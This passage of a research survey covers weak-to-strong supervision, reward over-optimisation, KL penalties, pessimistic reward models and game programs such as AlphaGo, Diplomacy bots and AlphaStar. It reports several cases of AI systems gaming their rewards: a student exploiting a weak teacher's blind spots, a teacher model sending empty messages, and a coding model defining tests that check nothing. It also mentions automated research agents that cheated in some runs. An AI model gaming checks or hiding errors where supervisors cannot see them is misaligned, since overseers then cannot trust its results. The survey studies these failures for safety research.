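The two students trained on different puzzles, which helps explain how weak labels could beat correct ones. The filter mostly keeps easy puzzles, and about 95 per cent of the labels it keeps are correct. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave the directly taught student the same filtered puzzles but corrected the wrong labels, it solved 43.6 per cent, slightly fewer than with the uncorrected labels. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the filter chose. A little came from moves that the answer key marks as wrong but that a chess engine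 rates at least as highly as the official answer.

The trust network works less well when the format of the task changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs correct labels. For work that people can't check, these would have to come from easier work that they can check, and the network would have to stay reliable on the harder work. The mathematics result gives some support for this, since the network had learned from easier problems. But on the harder problems used for training, only 69 per cent of the answers it kept were correct.

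An engineer who has some correct labels from the new task can limit the share of wrong labels that get through. If someone has checked n of the trusted answers, the true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most the observed rate plus √(1.5/n). Certifying an error rate below 10 per cent takes at least 150 checked answers, and certifying one below 1 per cent takes about 15,000. The bound holds when the threshold for trusting an answer is fixed in advance, and it applies to cases like those checked.

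### Which teacher to choose

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the most accurate of several weak teachers can be the wrong one to choose, because a student doesn't inherit all of a teacher's errors.

The earlier student predicts delays from the weather and can't see a parcel's colour. The true delays are three minutes for the brown parcel in the rain and none for the red parcel in dry weather. One teacher predicts three minutes for both trips, and another predicts two minutes and none. Their summed squared errors are 9 and 1. But the student can't learn a delay for the dry trip, so the worse teacher's student is right on both trips, while the better teacher's student is a minute out on the rainy one.

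More unlabelled trips wouldn't help the firm choose between the teachers. If the true delays had been two minutes and none, the teachers' labels and the two students would have been the same, but the other teacher would have been the right choice. Some correct labels would settle the choice, and Li and Cai show that the number needed to weight the teachers well grows with the number of teachers and not with the size of the student. Their proofs cover linear students with squared error, and their experiments use artificial data.

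Burns and colleagues had already found that a model trained on weak labels may need only a few correct ones to perform well. On a sample of language tasks, they trained a large model on weak labels and then fitted a simple linear readout of its internal state to correct ones. Accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 72 for a readout of the original model and 82 for full training on correct labels.

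In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), teachers labeled unfamiliar kinds of data, and a student learned how much weight to give each teacher. The student typically gave the most weight to the best teacher, though it had no information about the teachers' accuracy. Li and Cai's result means that this isn't guaranteed in general.

### Criticism instead of labels

A supervisor who can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer skips a step. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. Accuracy on the first try rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on following detailed instructions, from 71.7 to 75.0 on competition mathematics and from 50.5 to 52.0 on graduate-level science. The critic itself solved only 40 per cent of the mathematics problems.

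Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, because the comparison model did not revise its answers. With 16 tries at each instruction, at least one try succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time without revision and 90.8 per cent with the critic's comments. The figure was still 88.0 per cent when the researchers deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, wherever they could find such comments. On the science questions, however, these harmful comments eliminated the gain.

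The researchers also trained the larger model to answer as if it had already received good criticism. They kept only comments that led to a correct revised answer, so this version also requires knowing the correct answers.

Another option is to copy how a weak model *changed* instead of what it does. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student that solved 56.7 per cent of a set of competition problems and a smaller teacher that solved 51.3. Training the student to match the teacher dragged it down to about 50. They then compared the teacher with its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, and aimed for

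new probability ∝ student's probability × (teacher's probability after / before)^(1/α)

where α sets how closely the student stays to its starting point. This raised the student to 63.1 per cent. The bracket is the density ratio that reinforcement learning produced in the teacher. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the logarithm of that ratio is the reward it learned from, apart from scale and a constant, so the student in effect trains on the teacher's old reward. That reward came from checking answers to mathematics problems. The teacher was weak, but the supervision was not.

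### When the mistakes are easy to learn

Weak supervision can fail when the teacher's errors follow a pattern that the student finds easier to learn than the truth.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels, or only labels for easier tasks. In one task, the model had to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. On statements by politicians and other public figures, almost every method that was supposed to judge factual accuracy followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. When at least 99 per cent of the computer commands in the training data were safe, no method that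 learned from those commands could rank a safe command above a malicious one more than three-quarters of the time.

These tests did not include weak-to-strong training, but one of the methods tested, contrast-consistent search, is also the first step of the Claude agents' method that had a PGR of 0.93. The search looks for a direction inside a model along which a statement and its opposite get opposite values. The agents' method then uses the teacher's labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". If the search finds a direction for what a particular person believes instead of what is true, labels from a teacher who shares those beliefs won't correct it.

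Sometimes the model lacks the concept to be elicited. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a case in which a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun. A method that looks for labels the model finds consistent did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) tests whether a strong student model with a conflicting goal would misbehave in cases its weak teacher can't judge. The teacher trained the student to prefer harmless answers, while another part of the training rewarded harmful or merely helpful ones. Among the cases the student got right without the conflict but wrong with it, the researchers counted those where a strong model is confident of the right answer and the weak teacher is not. Almost every experiment had some, and their share grew with the gap in ability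 between teacher and student.

Calling this deception suggests more than the experiment shows. Where the teacher is unsure, its labels do less to counteract the competing reward, so errors would concentrate there even without any intent to mislead. The share of errors in these areas should also grow with the capability gap between student and teacher, because a stronger student knows more that its teacher doesn't. For safety, though, where the errors occur matters more than why, because these are the errors the supervisor is least able to notice. A chain of intermediate teachers reduced the problem only a little. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) suggests monitoring how much the strong model's confidence varies, as an early warning that it is confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots.

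### What a high PGR shows

Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. Researchers also use them to decide which methods to keep. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The Claude agents could ask for a score as often as they liked.

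Luck in picking the best score can't explain a PGR of 0.97. If 200 methods all had a true PGR of 0.2 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.34 on average. The greater risk is that a search guided by correct answers finds methods that suit only one dataset. A supervisor without correct answers could not run that search and would have to borrow a method from a task where they are available, so the relevant evidence is how well methods transfer. When transferred, the agents' methods reached a PGR as high as 0.94 on mathematics, but they also made a student worse on code and produced no measurable gain in production.

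Developing methods on several tests seems to help them generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, using three to five public tests for each. In all ten cases the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods developed on a single test did not generalise. The researchers excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs in which they found cheating. They chose these problems partly because tests can measure success, and contrast them with tasks where flawed human judgement would let an automated researcher's errors through.

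Even a PGR that transfers is an average. With a teacher at 60 per cent and a ceiling of 90, a PGR of 0.97 leaves the student wrong about 11 per cent of the time, and the score is the same whether those errors are scattered or all lie in the teacher's blind spots. Someone with the correct answers can check which is the case, but Canavan and colleagues warn that without them, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

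## Experiments that optimise a reward close to demonstrations

Unlike a student trained on labels, a learner given only a reward has no answers to copy, and it can raise the reward in ways that no demonstrator would choose. Designers therefore keep it close to the demonstrations with quantilizers, KL penalties or pessimism. Experiments can measure how well these methods prevent such behaviour and what drawbacks they have.

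### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer tasks, with recorded human play as the demonstrations:

| Task | Human runs | Proxy reward | True reward | What an unrestrained learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
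| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy reward and trained an imitator on the best half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of them. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the unrestrained learner on all three tasks, which were Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. Compared with an imitator trained on all the runs, they did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, and were clearly better only in Hopper when trained on the best hundredth.

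The quantilizer guarantee fits Video Pinball best, because it covers hidden effects that are never beneficial, and trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. Carey notes that the experiments differ from the theorem in two ways. The learner has only a sample of runs instead of the players' actual policy, and the trained network only approximates the top share. A shortage of data probably made both problems worse, since the best hundredth of the pinball runs is only about four runs, compared with 38 for Hopper. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't even reliably raise the proxy reward, so the quantilizers seem to have failed to imitate the better games, regardless of any hidden harm.

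### Copying the best runs or recombining them

Copying only the best runs is also a standard baseline in offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) compares it with copying every run and with the paper's own method, implicit Q-learning, which learns the value of the better recorded actions without estimating the value of any action outside the log. In the Hopper rows below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. In the maze rows, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

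| Data | Copy everything | Copy the best tenth | Offline learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 52.9 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper, a learner's whole history up to mediocre | 18.1 | 75.9 | 94.7 |
| Hopper, half mediocre and half expert | 52.5 | 110.9 | 91.5 |
| Medium maze | 0.0 | 5.4 | 71.2 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 |

When the data include many complete expert runs, copying the best tenth of the runs is enough, and here it beats the more elaborate method. In the mazes, few recorded trips lead from the start to the goal, so the learner has to join pieces of different trips, and copying almost always fails.

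The demonstrators in these logs are computer programs. The ranking can reverse with human demonstrators. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found that offline reinforcement learning did well on data from partly trained programs but struggled on data from people operating a robot arm, where an imitator with a memory of recent states did better. People act partly on what they have just done, which a log that records only the current state leaves out.

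### Learning the reward from a ranking

The offline learners above receive the true reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed that a ranking of the demonstrations can sometimes replace it. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give each recorded run a total reward R. It assumes that the chance of run 1 ranking above run 2 is

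1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

A demonstration that leads another by one point of learned reward has a 73 per cent chance of ranking higher, and a lead of three points raises the chance to 95 per cent. A reinforcement learner practises in the game until it scores highly on the learned reward. On Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policy often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration, because a ranking shows the direction of improvement as well as how far the demonstrators got.

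Later methods needed no human ranking. The same group's D-REX, also from 2019, added random actions to an imitator's runs and assumed that noisier runs were worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, fitted a curve to how performance falls as noise increases. Their table-tennis robot returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstration, with 40 per cent more topspin.

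These methods don't keep the final policy near the demonstrations. They work if the features that distinguish mediocre play from bad play also distinguish good play from mediocre play. Developers of language models use the same formula to train a reward model on people's choices between answers, but as optimisation against that model continues, higher-scoring answers eventually stop being better.

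### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where it breaks in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judgement. It chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score well:

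- best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the gain disappears when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For example, if the gain peaks at 4 nats, then at 16 nats the policy is no better than the original. For reinforcement learning, the divergence at which the gain disappears is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

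Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so stopping training earlier would have worked as well.

### When the exploit is close by

The rise before the fall is not guaranteed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates exactly what happens when a model has only five possible outputs and one of two faulty proxies:

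| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs and produces the familiar rise and fall in true reward. Copying earns a true reward of 0.31. Best-of-n raises this to 0.68 at n = 8, but it falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and ends at 0.10.

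Proxy B overrates the most common output. Taking whichever of two draws has the higher proxy reward raises that reward from 0.75 to 0.85 but lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, at a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats. A tighter limit on the divergence would reduce this loss but couldn't turn it into a gain. With a KL penalty, the first small step away from the base policy changes the true reward in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward under the base policy, and for proxy B that covariance is negative.

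A limit on KL divergence restricts how much the proxy's overestimate can grow. The growth is at most M × √(KL/2), where M is the difference between the proxy's largest and smallest errors. For the better of two draws under proxy B, this bound is 0.27 and the actual growth is 0.23. The bound still allows enough error to make the policy much worse.

The two faults call for different safeguards. Under the base policy, proxy B has a correlation of −0.43 with the true reward, so someone who scored a few dozen ordinary outputs by hand would probably notice the problem. Proxy A has a high correlation of 0.93, and its fault appears only once optimisation has made rare outputs common. Staying close to the base policy's ordinary behaviour helps against this second kind of error.

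A proxy can also overrate a policy far from the base by less than one close to it. In another of Wahi's examples, the overestimate is smaller for a policy 0.28 nats from the base than for one 0.013 nats away, because the more distant policy moves towards outputs that the proxy scores correctly.

### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested a KL limit on a real language model, Mixtral, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The learner wrote the teacher's lines, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The learner's reward was how positive a classifier rated the student's replies. Its KL divergence from the unmodified model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over each conversation. The researchers built this limit into the network because an ordinary penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty stopped restraining the learner once it found a high-reward strategy,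 and a strong one kept it from learning at all.

The learner learned to send empty messages. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward, and a teacher that sent an empty message usually received an empty reply. Starting this pattern used most of the KL budget. Continuing it added little KL divergence, because after several empty lines the unmodified model also predicts more empty lines. When another language model compared conversations, it rated the unmodified teacher better than the 10-nat learner 85 per cent of the time, and better than the 20-nat learner 89 per cent of the time.

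In longer conversations, the same total budget was spread over more words, so the average divergence per word fell. Empty lines were still as common as in shorter conversations under the 10-nat limit, and more common under the 20-nat limit. A developer who tracks only the average per word could therefore wrongly conclude that a policy is becoming more like its demonstrators.

### Limiting states instead of actions

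Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on what a policy does in each state with penalties on which states and actions it ends up visiting. Their four multi-step tasks each have a proxy that leaves something out:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed. An unrestrained learner blocks the motorway on-ramps, so that cars already on the motorway move freely and the others wait indefinitely.
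- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- In a simulator of patients with diabetes, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

Without a penalty, the learner did worse than the base policy on all four. The next table shows the share of the available gain that each penalty kept. The available gain is the difference in performance between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

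| Task | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| Insulin | −3% | 81% | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 18% | 37% | 124% |

(The 124 per cent means that training on the true reward didn't find the best policy, so it isn't a real ceiling.)

In the insulin task, a penalty on actions left no improvement at any strength tested, because one strong enough to stop small dosing changes from accumulating also prevented useful changes. A penalty on visits kept most of the gain. In the pandemic task, the best penalty of any kind kept only about a fifth of the gain.

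These figures are optimistic in one respect, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer with only a proxy reward couldn't identify.

They also tested a language model, where a whole answer counts as one action and the two kinds of penalty are the same. A large reward model supplied the true score, which was 16.4 for the base policy, 16.8 with a KL penalty, 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty and 9.2 with no penalty. The penalty mainly prevented a collapse, and the improvement over the base policy was small.

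### Doubting the reward instead

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the base policy, good or bad. Pessimism lowers the reward only where the evidence for it is weak. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply the idea to summaries of online posts:

1. Train a reward model on people's choices between summaries.
2. Draw 64 summaries of a post from an imitator, and take the one that the reward model scores highest.
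3. Adjust the reward model to lower that summary's score relative to an ordinary one, while still fitting people's choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train a policy on the final reward model.

An automatic judge compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The imitator won 25.6 per cent of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against people | KL divergence in nats |
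|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 12 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114 |

With the pessimistic reward, the policy could move 114 nats from its base without collapsing, but it did only 0.6 percentage points better than with the ordinary reward and a penalty. None of the four policies exceeded the human writers, which would require winning more than half the time. The second-best policy ended up about as far from its base as the 10-nat limit allowed the silent teacher to go, so policies at the same distance can improve greatly or clearly decline.

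Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-n. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. A large prediction error marks an answer as unfamiliar, and they subtract this error from its score. A model with three billion weights then answered problems from three test sets, choosing from up to 512 attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

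| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus unfamiliarity | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Hard general reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Pessimism greatly reduced the decline. But on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better still. The small network had seen only answers to school mathematics problems, so what carried over to general reasoning was probably something simple, perhaps formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a very high score to a wrong answer that left out the required final line. In another, subtracting unfamiliarity moved a correct answer that included this line from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

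### What staying close costs

Whether a KL penalty is worth its cost depends on how easily the learner can exploit the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small language models on school mathematics. The reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the answer or from another language model acting as judge. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

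| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When the rule scored answers, the KL penalty lowered accuracy, by eight points in the smaller model. When the judge scored them, the penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy by only a few points, but the larger model improved clearly with it and failed almost completely without it. Without a penalty, a model could learn to get high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers of recent open models have dropped the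 KL penalty when a rule can check the work.

The gradient penalty in the last column discourages solutions where a small change to the model's weights would sharply change the reward, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. It doesn't measure distance from the base policy. It did best in all four rows, though it could favour a wrong answer that the proxy overrates broadly and evenly.

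Chen, Zhu and colleagues had found a similar drawback earlier in *ODIN* (2024), where chatbots exploited the reward by writing longer answers, which scored better. A stronger KL penalty stopped answers from growing, but it also pulled the model back towards the imitator and lowered its score against the imitator. They instead trained a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that doesn't, and discarded the length output.

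Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured both sides of the trade-off in programming. Their grader had a loophole: it accepted a test function that the model wrote itself, so a program could pass by defining a test that checks nothing. Averaged over four prompts, the results were:

| Training | Problems solved | Answers that used the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
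| Reward, no penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Reward with KL penalty under a different prompt | 44.2% | Under 0.1% |

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated cheating but kept only about a fifth of the accuracy gain. In the last row, the model trains on programming under one prompt, while the penalty applies to its behaviour without that prompt. This allows changes to how it programs but discourages changes to its general behaviour. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model then rarely tries the loophole, so the reward rarely reinforces it. The difference in cheating is clear, but the difference in accuracy is less certain because the whole gain is under five points and results varied by one to six points between training runs.

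The share of the gain that remains under the usual KL penalty varies widely: about a fifth in Zhao and colleagues' programming task, between none and 70 per cent in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators, and 84 and 99 per cent in the mathematics tests with a rule. It was highest where the reward was hard to exploit and the penalty was least necessary. Where the reward was easy to exploit, better-designed penalties sometimes recovered most of the gain, but the researchers could tell only because they had the true reward for comparison.

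## Go, chess and other game programs that began from human play

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from human games and then beat the best human players. It combined copying, practice against itself and search (working through possible continuations before choosing a move). Its developers tested it with parts removed, which showed roughly where the extra skill came from. Human games were a natural starting point because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, no scientist had found successful hand-written rules for judging Go positions.

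### What each part of AlphaGo added

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that played the European champion, Fan Hui. The researchers trained networks to predict human moves, using 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server. The most accurate network predicted the human move in 57.0 per cent of new positions. AlphaGo used a smaller, faster network that did so in 55.4 per cent.

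A copy of the imitator then played against earlier versions of itself for a day, with a reward only for winning. It ended up beating the original in more than 80 per cent of games, a lead of about 240 rating points. To choose moves in real games, AlphaGo added search:

1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position. A move's score is its average result so far plus a bonus, which is proportional to the imitator's probability for that move and shrinks each time the search tries it.
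2. On reaching a new position, estimate who will win. Half of the estimate comes from a value network, trained on 30 million self-play games, and half from quickly playing the game out.
3. Use this estimate to update the average results of the moves that led there.
4. After many repetitions, play the move that the search tried most often.

The bonus in step 1 uses the original imitation network because the stronger self-play network performed worse there. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

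| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 1,517 |
| Imitator and search, with quick play-outs only | 2,416 |
| The same, plus the value network | 2,890 |
| The same, on many machines | 3,140 |

On this scale Fan Hui had a rating of 2,908, and a commercial program ranked 6 dan had 1,929, so the imitator alone was probably weaker than the players it had copied. The quick play-outs also relied on patterns from human games, so the first 900 points of improvement came from human-trained parts and the exact rules of Go. The value network added about 470 more. This split depends on the order in which the parts are added, since the rating was 2,177 with the value network but no play-outs. The version that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster, informal ones.

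### Move 37

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google, DeepMind's parent company, reported that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui says that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The figure is therefore a model's prediction rather than a count of moves people made in that position.

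If the figure is accurate, a policy that always played move 37 in that position would have a density ratio of 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer would play the move at most once in 1,000 tries. To play it every time, a quantilizer would need a q of 0.0001 or less, and the theorem's limit on hidden harm would be at least 10,000 times the demonstrators' hidden harm.

A KL limit is more permissive for a single move. Always playing move 37 uses ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, so a limit of 10 nats for the whole game would allow it but leave only about 0.8 nats for the other moves. Even conventional play would exceed that limit. Always choosing a move that people choose half the time uses 0.69 nats per move, or about 52 nats over the 75 moves that each player makes in a typical game.

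AlphaGo had no such limit. The imitator's probabilities gave likely moves a bonus early in the search, but the bonus faded with repeated trials, so the search could choose a move with good enough results, however low its probability. Human raters might also have rejected the move, since one commentator suspected a mistake and double-checked his screens. Silver and Sutton object to human raters because of cases like this.

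Google gave the same one-in-10,000 figure for Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Evidently, a champion can think of a move that the model rates as very improbable. AlphaGo's search spends little time on replies it rates as this unlikely, which may be why it had not worked out a good response.

### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and used no human games. It still learned by copying, but the demonstrator was its own search. The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, so training the network to predict those moves improves it. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

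| Program | Started from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Unlike Zero, Master started from human games, but it also used hand-designed features and play-outs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games.

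A cleaner comparison used the same kind of network for both approaches. The version trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours. Although it was now the weaker player, the human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves better, at 54.3 per cent against 49.0.

AlphaGo Zero's play overlapped a great deal with human play. After 40 days of training, its network's first choice matched the professional's move 51.3 per cent of the time. Along the way it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations.

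Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess engine Stockfish. It also independently discovered the 12 most popular human openings. In these games, human data gave a faster start but was not necessary for superhuman play.

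### Copying people and copying an engine

Maia's developers trained a network much like AlphaZero's on human games and left out the search. Maia can outplay the people it copies, but it is an ordinary club player compared with AlphaZero. Its developers intended this because they wanted to predict human moves.

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a network that reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess without searching ahead. Its training positions came from human games, but it learned from Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish is far stronger than any person, and the network didn't surpass it. The result shows that a network can absorb much of what an engine finds by search, but it provides little evidence of how far a model can get from human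 moves alone.

### When the other players are people

In Go and chess, what helps one player hurts the other equally. Perfect play in such a game guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so in principle a policy that plays perfectly doesn't need to know how people play. In Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players form alliances, break them and move at the same time, and a player's success depends on what the others expect. A program that has practised only with copies of itself may rely on conventions that people don't share.

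*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses a method called piKL, which keeps the search close to an imitator of human players by applying the usual KL penalty, with weight λ. In Diplomacy, piKL also has to predict what the other players will do, so it repeatedly adjusts each player's choices in response to the others' while keeping every player close to the imitator.

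In the version of Diplomacy without messages, one setting of λ predicted human moves as accurately as the imitator did and won 1.4 times as often against strong programs. Another setting beat search with no penalty and predicted human moves much better than that search did. Here the penalty improved play because it gave the program a more realistic model of the other players, a benefit separate from any protection against hidden harm.

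In chess and Go, search with a penalty on KL divergence from a human-imitating policy won more than 85 per cent of games against that imitator, a lead of about 300 rating points. It also predicted human moves better than the imitator did. People look ahead before they move, and an imitator that picks each move in one step misses some of this planning. A policy can therefore move closer to human play as it moves away from the imitator, so KL divergence from an imitator can overstate how far the policy has departed from its demonstrators.

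Later programs using this method played against people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added self-play with the same kind of penalty. Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero (2022) added a language model to negotiate with the other players. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

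These are real gains over most human players, though much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. They depend on a model of how people behave now. If people learned to recognise the program and treat it differently, that model would no longer be accurate.

### StarCraft, with and without new games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, shows how much practice can improve a learner that is kept near human play. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a program to imitate human games, and it ranked above 84 per cent of human players. They then trained it by reinforcement learning against a league of other programs, with a KL penalty that kept it near the original imitator. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of players.

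AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play helped because a learner that tries StarCraft moves at random will almost never find a working strategy. The league it trained in included programs meant to find weaknesses in the main ones, so AlphaStar met a wider range of opponents than it would have by playing only itself.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) tests how much of the gain is possible from a fixed set of human replays. Its best learner won 90 per cent of games against AlphaStar's earlier imitator, a lead of about 380 rating points. This is encouraging evidence that offline reinforcement learning can work with human demonstrators, since it struggled with human demonstrations of robot-arm tasks. But the imitator was an older one, so better copying may explain part of the lead, and the result does not show that the learner would beat the people who played the recorded games.

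### Beating superhuman Go programs

All these ratings measure performance against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for the worst-case performance of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

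Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far beyond human strength. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home computers.

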